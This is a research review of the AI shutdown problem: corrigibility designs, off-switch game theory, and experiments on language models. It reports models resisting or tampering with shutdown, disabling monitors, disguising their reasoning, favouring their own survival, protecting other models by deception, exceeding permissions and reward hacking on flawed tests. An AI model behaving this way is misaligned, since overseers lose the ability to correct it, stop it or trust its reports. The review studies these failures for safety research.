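The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for disobedience. Suppose they are 7 for waiting, 5 for the switch, 4 for truthfulness, 3 for side effects and 1 for the task. Waiting and truthfulness each score 1 or −1, the switch and side effects each score from −1 to 0, and the task scores from −1 to 1. Waiting leaves the switch working, so an agent that waits but lies, has the worst side effects and fails at the task scores 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1. An agent that acts without waiting scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so waiting is better however the other parts turn out.

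Nayebi states that the gaps between the weights avoid the no-go result. But the five parts still add up to a single number, and an agent that could replace this sum with a much larger constant would gain by tampering. A revised version of the design also penalises changes to the agent's own values, but if the agent is patient enough, the gain from the theorem's tampering action could outweigh that penalty too. The design's protection comes from what it rewards and from an environment where the agent gains less by tampering.

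An obedient agent can still do harm if the human doesn't prevent it. Suppose carrying out a plan is worth −2 to people and shutdown is worth −1, but the human approves every plan. An agent that meets the requirements will ask for approval, tell the truth and then carry out the harmful plan. Nayebi proves that a careful human can prevent this in a single decision, provided that shutting down immediately wouldn't be harmful on average.

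The guarantee becomes much weaker when the agent makes many decisions. The proof works directly only if γ is below a threshold of at most 1/3, which means a reward three steps away counts for less than 4% as much as an immediate one. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests limiting the size of the rewards. The bound on the chance of a failure also grows quickly with the number of decisions. For ten decisions at γ = 0.3, the bound multiplies any error in the learned objective or the agent's planning by more than 70,000, and then by a further factor that depends on the weights. A separate guarantee that people benefit applies only if every safe history achieves the highest possible task utility and there are no errors.

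The work is entirely theoretical, and Nayebi describes it as a guide to what developers should estimate rather than a ready solution for current language models. The most obvious practical drawback is that the agent asks for approval before every action. Thornley's worry about trained aversions also applies, since developers have to teach the agent to recognise everything that could make the off switch less effective.

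### Letting the agent want shutdown

In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) give up the third requirement and propose agents whose final goal is to be shut down. If such an agent gains access to its own off button, it will press the button. This acts as a tripwire, because an agent that works out how to escape human control will shut down instead of harming people.

To get useful work from such an agent, people have to keep the button out of its reach and make shutdown depend on the work. The agent then has a reason to manipulate them into pressing the button, as in the example where shutdown was worth 12. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge this challenge but argue that it isn't very serious. Their case seems strongest for an agent that can reach the button more easily than it can frighten people into pressing it.

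### Having no preference about how long to run

Thornley proposes dropping completeness. An agent with *incomplete* preferences can lack a preference between two options without being exactly indifferent. If it were indifferent between a short run with 4 facts and a long run with 4, adding a fact to the short run would make it prefer that run. If its preferences are incomplete, it can still have no preference after the addition. It can therefore prefer more facts to fewer among runs of equal length and have no preference between any short run and any long one. The second theorem no longer applies, and the agent has no reason to give anything up for a longer run.

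*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such agents are called *POST-agents*, after "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". The agents collected coins in small grid worlds, where they could press a button to make the run longer. Cullen and colleagues wanted them to choose among the possible lengths at random and then collect as many coins as they could in the time available. The *neutrality* score is highest when all lengths are equally likely, and the *usefulness* score is the share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length of its run. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both.

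Thorstad objects that an agent can be useful by this definition and still collect far fewer coins than it could. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run and 100 in a long one. A POST-agent gets a perfect score by choosing each length half the time, which yields 50.5 coins on average. An ordinary agent would choose the long run and collect 100. The number of coins lost can grow without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. With two lengths, the loss stays below half of the best result, but with more lengths it could be a larger share. Thorstad calls such a loss a *safety tax*. He also notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

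Much of this loss is arguably intended, because the ordinary agent in the grid worlds gets the extra coins by extending its own run, which the design is meant to prevent. The loss is a drawback when people want the agent to keep itself going, for instance by charging its battery. A developer could handle some of these cases separately, such as by having someone else charge the battery.

### Scoring actions as if the agent could refuse

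Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, raises another objection to having an agent compare only runs of the same length. When such an agent plans for a long run, it treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed, so the method doesn't fully ensure corrigibility. Hudson instead starts from almost any goal and constructs a version that accepts updates, treating shutdown as one kind of update.

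The first step gives the agent a way to refuse any update without setting back its goal, so it has no reason to disable the shutdown button. The second step scores each action by the value it would have under the original goal if the agent refused all updates, whether or not it actually refuses them. Accepting and refusing an update then score the same, and a small bonus for accepting breaks the tie.

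For example, suppose a robot can go straight to its target and risk a shutdown request, or first make a detour to disable the request signal. With a bonus of 0.1, the scores might be as follows.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable the signal, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
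| Disable the signal, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the robot goes straight there and refuses requests. If the designer forbids refusal, the robot disables the signal, because 9 is more than 5. Under the transformed goal, the robot also goes straight there but accepts requests.

The robot always picks the action with the highest immediate score, but that score includes a forecast of long-term results. In Thornley's terms, the construction makes the agent impatient, while the forecast preserves the benefits of patience. The robot also avoids building the arm that presses the button on tails, because doing so doesn't raise its score. Even an agent that refused the resulting shutdown would still have had bad luck with the coin.

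Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and loses no performance compared with the original goal before a request arrives. The theorem covers every goal that doesn't value the agent's own goal for its own sake. The performance comparison also assumes that an action leads to the same outcomes whichever goal the agent has. Under this assumption, no corrigible goal does better by the standards of the original goal.

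This approach still leaves the difficulty of meeting its conditions. Refusing an update must not lower the agent's score, and every other way of preventing one must lower it, because otherwise the agent would have no reason to avoid those other ways. The score also depends on forecasts, which a complex agent would have to learn. Both versions of an action use the same forecast, so an error in the forecast alone doesn't make refusal more attractive. However, if training failed to instil the transformed goal, the agent would still have a working way to refuse shutdown.

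Hudson also adds a large penalty for actions that create agents without this kind of goal, which would prevent the fault with the construction machinery. The proof assumes the designer already knows which actions these are, and Hudson leaves a full definition to later work.

In one grid-world experiment, an agent had to pass tiles that might send shutdown signals, some through a channel the designer had approved and others through an unapproved one. The agent was meant to disable only the unapproved channel. The transformation produced this behaviour at a high rate, while agents with ordinary training, rewards for updates or forced acceptance almost never showed it. In a second experiment, the agent picked fruit and could receive an update to its goal. The transformation came closest to the intended policy, but a large reward for accepting updates did about as well overall.

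Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could complete only by exploiting the tests. The models knew that a monitor was reading their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected an intention to exploit the tests. The table shows averages for the three models.

| | Goal of passing the tests | Same goal, told how to disable the monitor | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
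| Exploited the tests | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The transformed goal almost eliminated attempts to avoid shutdown, but the models exploited the tests as often as before. The theory predicts this, because the transformation keeps the original goal and changes only how the agent responds to correction. Hudson gave the models the transformed goal in a prompt, so the experiment shows that they could follow a description of it. Training a model to have such a goal would be a harder test.

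### Preferences before and after a request

Thorstad doubts that Thornley's theorems show that shutdown is difficult in the cases that matter most for existential risk. He considers only agents whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, and asks whether they would stop when people told them to. He also drops the requirement that an agent not cause its own shutdown, since such a shutdown could be desirable in these cases.

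Thorstad's main objection is that the first theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has made a request. His dog would rather eat something foul than leave it, but drops it on command. An artificial agent's preferences could likewise depend on whether people have asked it to stop.

A request could change those preferences by providing information. Suppose carrying on is normally worth 10 to the agent, shutdown is worth 4 and a disaster is worth −1,000. If the chance of a disaster is one in 10,000, carrying on is worth about 9.9. If an urgent request raises the agent's estimate of that chance to 1%, carrying on is worth −0.1, so the agent prefers to shut down. The agent could also care about respecting the request itself, but then it would no longer be indifferent to whether it interfered with the button, and the theorem would not apply.

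The first reply does not contradict Thornley's theorem, which predicts that an agent that has come to prefer shutdown will try to cause it. The dispute is about which agents would come to prefer shutdown. A request gives an agent a reason to stop only if the agent considers the disaster bad or cares what people want. If its only goal is to calculate digits of pi, and the disaster wouldn't interfere with the calculation, the request gives it no reason to stop. Thorstad writes that his dog does not always do what he wants, "but he will not eat me," and again asks for an argument that agents would be as unconcerned about people as the pi calculator.

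An agent whose preferences change only after a request can also have a reason to prevent the request. A dog that drops food on command may learn to eat where nobody can see it. Similarly, a patient agent that foresees a request might hide what it is doing, unless it already cares about what people would want if they knew. Thorstad's version of the problem requires that the agent not prevent requests, so his solution needs the agent to have that concern from the start.

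Thorstad also objects to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that an agent's goal is drawn at random, arguing that the agent may have learned to comply with shutdown requests in general, including in situations it never encountered in training. Whether it has depends on what its training covered, and Thorstad agrees that including many shutdown requests in training could improve safety.

He concludes that developers should find out how likely shutdown resistance is, and where it comes from, before they accept a large loss of performance to prevent it. His main example of a design with such a loss is the POST-agent. The objection is weaker against Hudson's construction, which, under its assumptions, loses no performance until someone requests an update.

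## Using uncertainty about human values to make an agent defer

In the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues design the robot from the start to care about what people want. Because it is unsure how good its plan is for the human, it can treat a press of the off switch as evidence that the plan was bad. If this works, the robot accepts shutdown, the central requirement of corrigibility, without a special rule about the switch.

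### Why waiting is never worse

Let U be the value of the robot's plan to the human, with shutdown counting as 0. The human knows U and, if the robot waits for a decision, lets the plan go ahead only if U is at least 0. For any value of U,

- acting at once yields U,
- switching off yields 0,
- waiting yields U or 0, whichever is larger.

Waiting is therefore at least as good as either alternative in every case, so it is also at least as good on average, whatever the robot believes. If the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better. This result holds whatever the human wants, as long as they know what they want and choose accordingly.

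Suppose the plan is worth 4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 2.4 − 2, or 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 2.4, because the human stops the plan whenever it is bad.

This works only because the human's choice depends on the plan's value. If lightning would shut the robot down half the time, whether the plan was good or bad, waiting would be worth 0.2 and the robot would do better to act immediately.

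### A human who makes mistakes

Now suppose the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 4 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 5 × *e* = 2.4 − 4.4*e*,

which is more than 0.4 only while *e* is below about 0.45.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. The robot needs only five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the chance that the human chooses correctly in each case. Waiting is better than acting when the harm the human would prevent is greater than the benefit they would block.

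Acting at once can be better than waiting for the human's decision only if the human sometimes refuses good plans. Mistaken approvals alone can't make it better, because a robot that acted at once would have carried out the same bad plans. The robot prefers acting to waiting exactly when it would still expect the plan to be good after the human refused it.

People would sometimes want an agent not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car has accurate information about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

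### A wrong model of what people want

The proof assumes that the U in the robot's calculation is the human's real utility. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens if a programmer gets it wrong. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot serves a human whose reward function it has to learn.)

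In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human. A risky action is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on a fact about the human's preferences that the robot doesn't know. In 10% of cases, the robot's reward function contains a sign error that turns the −50 into 54. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever it learns about the human, because its reward function rates both possible outcomes above the safe action. If the human orders it to shut down on the way, it ignores the order for the same reason.

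The risky action really is worth −50 in half of the faulty cases, or 5% of all cases, which contributes −2.5 to the average payoff. No case is worth more than 2, so the human's expected payoff is negative however well they play.

Carey then makes the shutdown order override the robot's choice. The human can now recommend the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one, which gives an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route that avoids the button, it takes that route and the expected loss returns.

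Checking the robot's predictions may not reveal the fault. Carey considers a robot that obeys for a trial period and takes over only if it has predicted the human's orders accurately. Suppose it represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human always orders the good one, so the robot's predictions look perfect, but after the trial it performs the bad one every time.

The theorem still holds for a robot with a correct model, but people want an off switch partly in case the model is wrong. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that developers can verify separately, in a system that has no incentive to remove or avoid it. To design such a system, developers would again face the problem of controlling an agent's incentives around its own off switch.

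### When each side knows something the other does not

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the shared goal and the rational human but lets each side see only part of the situation. In its main example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

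| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human has to decide from the version alone. On average, running the code is worth −1 on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0. The human therefore approves only on version 2.0, which gives an overall average value of 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. The human then knows that the code is modern whenever the assistant asks, and again approves only on version 2.0. The average rises to 1.75. If the assistant asked about legacy code, the human would refuse only on version 1.0, where the code works, so the assistant has good reason not to ask.

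Garber and colleagues prove that it is still optimal for the assistant to always wait if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, even if neither knows the full situation. They also prove that an assistant that knows everything the human knows never needs to ask.

Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant's best policy is to always wait if the human can see only the first digit. If the human can see the whole number, the best average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but to get it the assistant must run one type of code without asking.

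Communication has a similar effect. If the assistant can report everything it has seen, always waiting is optimal again. But Garber and colleagues also construct games in which adding a single message to the assistant's limited vocabulary makes it switch from always waiting to almost never waiting.

In all these games, the assistant skips the question only when doing so raises the human's expected payoff. Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff function may not capture everything people care about, so the policy that maximises it may still be undesirable.

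In the file-deletion game, the human understands what a question implies. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows what can go wrong when the human doesn't. A warehouse robot's sensors reveal that a shelf bracket will give way if the robot grabs an item at high speed. The grab is worth −840 on average with a faulty bracket and 430 with a sound one. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a fault at 30%, so the grab seems worth 49 on average and the operator would approve it.

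The robot can't cancel its own plan in this model, and asking would lose 100 without changing the decision, so it goes ahead. If both sides understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator would stop the grab and lose only the 100. Tong finds that repeated play can lead towards this understanding, as the operator learns from earlier questions and the results of earlier grabs.

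### Doubting the answer or avoiding it

A robot that has the right model may still doubt the human's answer. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) imagines an assistant called Rob deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with all values equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. Waiting for a reliable answer is worth 0.9 × 45, or 40.5, because there is a 90% chance that the booking is good for Alice, and it is then worth 45 on average.

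Alice's answer might mislead Rob, for example because Rob mishears her or she is deceiving herself. If this happens with probability ε, waiting is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. Neth can construct a similar case for any error rate above zero by making Rob more confident.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to the standard result that free information never makes a decision worse. Neth replies that when Rob defers, he gives up the choice as well as learning something. If ε is 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing Alice's answer and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book whatever Alice said. The standard result therefore gives Rob a reason to hear Alice's answer, but not to let her make the choice.

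Neth accepts that Rob is right to go ahead if a refusal would probably be a mistake, provided Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human values correctly. If signals can mislead, designers have to specify the prior correctly instead, which may be just as hard. A bad prior matters most when the plan is irreversible, as with a remedy for climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

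Neth's other objection is that an AI system may not maximise expected utility. Some decision theories give extra weight to bad outcomes, and an extreme version considers only the worst one. Suppose a robot can deliver a dose of medicine to a patient. With the dose, the outcome is worth 10 whether or not the patient needs it. Without the dose, the outcome is worth 11 if the patient doesn't need it and 0 if they do. The patient is equally likely to need it or not, and a nurse can tell which is true 99% of the time.

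Waiting for the nurse has an expected utility of about 10.4, so an expected-utility maximiser waits. The robot that considers only the worst outcome delivers the dose without asking, because a mistaken refusal by the nurse would give a utility of 0.

Agents may also turn down free information if they lack precise probabilities or aren't certain that they will update their beliefs correctly. Neth considers the second case realistic, since exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

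These objections are weaker if the human is always right and their decision takes effect automatically. Waiting is then at least as good as acting in every possible case, so even the cautious robot has no reason to bypass the nurse. An aversion to information matters when the robot hears the nurse's answer and then makes its own decision.

### What happens as the robot becomes certain

For the plan worth 4 or −5, the table shows how the case for waiting weakens as the robot becomes more confident.

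| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Gain from waiting if the human never errs | Human error rate above which the robot acts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 45% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 12% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 1.2% |
| 99.9% | 0.005 | 0.12% |

A robot that is certain a plan is good gains nothing by waiting for a human's approval. It is indifferent between asking and acting if the human never errs, and it acts without asking if the human might mistakenly refuse. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, in several models of imperfect human choice, a robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

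Even a small penalty for asking can outweigh the remaining gain, and at 99% confidence a penalty of 0.1 is enough. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) points out that a household robot that asked before picking up every mug would be nearly useless. Freedman and Gleave suggest people might prefer a robot that sometimes acts without asking when it is reasonably sure, but still shuts down when someone tells it to.

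They also show that a robot with many decisions ahead has a new reason to stay on. Suppose it will play 100 rounds and can choose plan A, worth −1, or plan B, worth 1. It proposes A, and the human orders it to shut down. With only one round it would obey, but with 99 left it does better to stay on and propose B. Freedman and Gleave solve this by letting the human also answer "wait", so the robot can infer from a shutdown order that no other plan is worth proposing.

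The robot could also become certain without asking the human. In the original game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide. At 60% confidence, waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 1.96. If the robot could study the human's past choices and then judge correctly 98% of the time, disabling the switch would be worth 2.31.

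If the robot is that accurate, the human benefits. But behaviour alone may not reveal what someone wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if an assistant interprets a person as acting alone, it can't become sure of their true goal when the action it sees also suits another goal. A robot with a wrong model may become certain anyway. In a comment on the post with Freedman, Gleave describes an AI that is convinced you love vanilla ice cream. When you ask for chocolate, it may conclude that you are biased against admitting that your tastes are plain.

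A designer could keep the robot deferential by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but this would make the robot less useful. Suppose the plan has a 99% chance of being good and the human errs 10% of the time. Acting at once is worth 3.91 and waiting is worth 3.56. A robot whose designer has set its confidence at 60% will wait, losing 0.35 on average. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, keeping a given incentive to wait meant losing more value when the robot had more actions to choose from.

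## Comparing the theorems with how current systems behave

The theorems assume an agent such as an optimal planner or a robot with exact beliefs about what a human wants. Language models may not meet those assumptions. Researchers can partly check this by watching what models do when someone tells them to stop, or when a flawed test scores their work.

### Telling an instrumental motive from other explanations

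Instrumental convergence is a claim about many goals, so a single episode is weak evidence for it. If a model disables its off switch while solving maths problems, we learn only what it did with one goal and one prompt. A better test would give the same model many different goals and check whether it resists shutdown mainly when the goal requires it to keep running. The evidence would be stronger still if models from several developers behaved alike.

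The same episode could have other causes. The instructions may be ambiguous, for instance if they require the model to finish a task and to allow shutdown without ranking the two. Training may have rewarded finishing tasks so consistently that the model continues by default. The model could also be imitating the many stories in its training text about machines that fight to survive.

If ambiguity is the cause, clearer instructions should remove the resistance. Resistance that serves a task should stop once the task is complete, while an imitated wish to survive shouldn't depend on the task. A habit of finishing tasks is the hardest explanation to distinguish from an instrumental motive, because in both cases the model would have no reason to resist once the task is complete.

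*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a test in which models working through a series of maths problems were asked partway through to shut down. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) also showed that some models tamper with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

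In a variant of the maths test, researchers counted a model as compliant only if it let the shutdown happen immediately. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in only 7% of 1,000 runs. When the prompt warned it that it must allow shutdown, it complied in 84%. When the prompt also put shutdown above every other instruction, it complied every time, as did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Gemini also complied every time under the original instructions if the shutdown came after it had finished the task. Some other wordings of the prompt reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it.

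These results are evidence against a general drive to survive, but instrumental convergence doesn't require one. Some safety researchers argue that a model is already reasoning instrumentally when it works out that it can't finish its task while switched off, and that the explicit order merely outweighed this reasoning. Others reply that goals set in a prompt are much less dangerous than goals a model carries from one context to another, because people can add a rule that shutdown comes first. The maths test provides evidence about one of the theorems' assumptions, that an agent acts on what shutdown would mean for its goal, but not about their conclusion on most goals, because the models had only one goal.

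### Stopping agents in the middle of their work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, used a wider range of tasks in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of coding agents at work and observed how models responded. The recordings covered 50 bug fixes from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 real conversations between developers and coding agents from SWE-chat. Seven models each received six versions of the request at ten points in each recording, which gave 63,000 responses. A model could stop, postpone or refuse, and it could first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator.

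Models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench. For the last column, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and hid 32 fake requests in files and query results that each model read while working.

| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without it | Fake requests obeyed |
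|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of the non-compliance seems to depend on whether a model can trust the request. Without the check, the models that complied most readily with genuine requests also tended to obey fake ones. An off switch that anyone can trigger by editing a file is a weak safeguard, so some of the non-compliance in the middle column is arguably sensible caution.

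This resembles the off-switch game, where deferring is worth less to the robot when the human's signal is unreliable. But the experiment didn't measure how sure the models were that their work would benefit the user, so it tests neither the assumptions nor the conclusion of the off-switch theorem.

Distrust can't explain all of the non-compliance. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, compared with 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench. In 12% to 26% of non-compliant responses, depending on the dataset, the model said that the task came first. In one case, Kimi K3 verified the request and then postponed shutdown because it hadn't submitted a finished fix. Stated reasons may not be the real ones, and about half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave none.

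In all three datasets, models complied most reliably when told that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the changes. On SWE-chat, non-compliance was 0.3% for this message and 2.7% for a plain order to stop. Cancelling a task removes the reason to finish it but not a reason to survive, so the difference suggests that these models were trying to finish their work. Kimi K3 treated one warning that the token budget was nearly used up as a reason to hurry, although the message also told it to stop.

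The theorem on retargetable procedures assumes that changing an agent's goal can change its response to shutdown. In tests by Biyani and colleagues across 150 different jobs, most models nearly always stopped when they could verify the shutdown request. This counts against the assumption for goals that people set in a prompt, at least in software work. Biyani and colleagues point out that goals a model acquired in training might lead to more resistance. They didn't test whether a model would try to prevent a shutdown request from being made.

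Some models may have recognised that they were being tested. Two other language models rated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average ratings were 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat, which was close to the 0.81 for real deployments.

In the maths test, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could change the shutdown mechanism itself. In *ShutdownMod*, the models mostly responded to a recording, and the experimenters blocked any commands they issued. Because the tests differ in this way, the low rates in *ShutdownMod* don't show that newer models resist shutdown less.

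### Keeping options, resources and a place in the world

A direct test of the orbit theorems would hold an environment fixed, give a model every permutation of the values assigned to the environment's outcomes, and count how often the model kept its options open. *ShutdownMod* varies the task, but only among software tasks that the agent can finish only if it keeps working. A fuller test would include goals that shutdown would advance or not affect. Other experiments test for self-preservation or power-seeking without varying the goal in this way.

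*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how often models favour keeping themselves over being replaced by a better candidate. A consistent judge would score 0%. Most models scored well above that, including some capable ones at 40–50%, while a Claude Sonnet model scored lowest, at 3.5%. The bias was strongest when the candidate was only slightly better and the choice was most open to argument. A model that cared only about choosing the better system would have no reason for this bias. A hidden goal could explain it, but imitation of self-serving human arguments could explain it equally well.

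Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models a task that would result in the shutdown of another AI model. All seven acted to protect the other model, and the researchers reported deception and interference with shutdown. Imitation seems a plausible explanation here too, since the other model's survival doesn't obviously help with the assigned task. The behaviour looks more like loyalty learned from human writing than a means to an end, though a goal that several AI systems shared could also produce it. Neither experiment shows whether different goals lead to the same behaviour, so neither bears on the theorems' conclusion.

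*Progress Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, covers March to June. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand how the evaluation scored them, rather than by wanting to steal the answers. Gaining access was therefore a means to another end, as in Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments. But the agents all aimed for a passing score, so the episode is little evidence that agents with different final goals would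 do the same.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* offers a simpler explanation for the conduct METR found in its earlier work: developers train models to be aggressive about solving problems, or at least about convincing people that they have solved them. If this is right, the behaviour supports the assumption that training on results produces systems that pursue results, but not the further conclusion that these systems will seek power whatever results they pursue.

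### How often models exploit flawed scoring

Reward hacking is easier to measure than an instrumental motive, because researchers can compare a model's score with the work it did. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step tasks that they could complete honestly or by taking shortcuts, such as skipping a required check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard tasks. The highest shortcut rates were 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and 11.8% for o3.

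Later models also cheat. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it analysed in the institute's cybersecurity tests sometimes tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to the news site The Decoder. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16% of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating. In an early version of one METR benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review from MIRI by Rogero (2026).

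We can't average these figures into a general rate, because they depend on the tasks, whether a model can inspect the scoring code, and what researchers count as an exploit (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026).

Cheating can make a score unreliable. METR (2026) estimated the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measure of the model's abilities.

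Asking a model not to cheat may have little effect. In a 2025 METR experiment that Rogero describes, a model reward hacked in 80% of runs, both with the original prompt and when the prompt asked it not to cheat. The rate was 70% when the prompt asked it not to "reward hack" and 95% when the prompt asked it to use methods the designer likely intended. These percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests few runs per prompt, so the differences may be noise.

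METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) also reports that models rejected cheating strategies when asked about them and showed that they knew users didn't want such behaviour. This gap between what models say and do weakens Thorstad's argument from GPT-4o's answer about curing cancer. AISI's results were less consistent, since the models it tested described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

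The hackability theorem of Skalse and colleagues is about which policies exist, whereas these rates depend on which policies training and prompting produce. For example, Thaman's harder tasks left the same shortcuts open, but an honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. The hacking rate rose in all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the second increase is too small to be significant by itself.

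Closing off shortcuts had a much larger effect. When Thaman restricted access to files and protected the scoring process, the average rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and task success barely fell. This fits the theorem's assumption that hackability depends on the policies available to the agent.

### Whether capability or training makes hacking more common

Wang and colleagues propose a hypothesis for why reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter, but the measurements don't show a consistent trend. Rogero cites two studies in which more capable models generally hacked more, with GPT models an exception in one and Claude models in the other. A third study found less hacking in more capable models. AISI found no clear relationship. In its tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated slightly less often than GPT-5.4, although METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested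 with the same setup.

Thaman's results also suggest that the type of training affects hacking more than capability does. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, but R1-Zero, trained mainly by reinforcement learning, had a hacking rate of 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for V3. Claude Opus 4.5 completed the most tasks and never hacked on the standard versions, while o3 completed almost as many and had the second-highest hacking rate.

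The two models' training differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. Some of the smaller rates are also doubtful. Thaman reports a rate of 0.4% for V3 on one family of tasks, which would require more than 200 observations, but the stated sample for that family is below 100. An error of this size would barely change the overall gap.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) follows the same models through successive stages of training. In three small Qwen models, hacking on a separate coding benchmark increased after fine-tuning on examples and then reinforcement learning. One model's rate was 0.03 after fine-tuning and 0.17 after reinforcement learning. The exploit on the benchmark differed from the one learned in training, so the models had acquired a broader tendency to exploit tests.

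A model can also find an exploit during a single long run. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three of five models hacked when playing a series of games, and the other two never did. The three often played several games before they discovered the exploit, and once they had used it, they almost always used it again. An evaluation that stops after one game would miss some of this behaviour.

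These findings are broadly consistent with the overoptimisation curves, in which more optimisation eventually lowers the true reward. But the findings compare stages or types of training and don't include measurements of true reward at each step, so they can't be used to check the shape of the curves. They are more directly relevant to the assumption that training can give a system a tendency that carries over to new situations.

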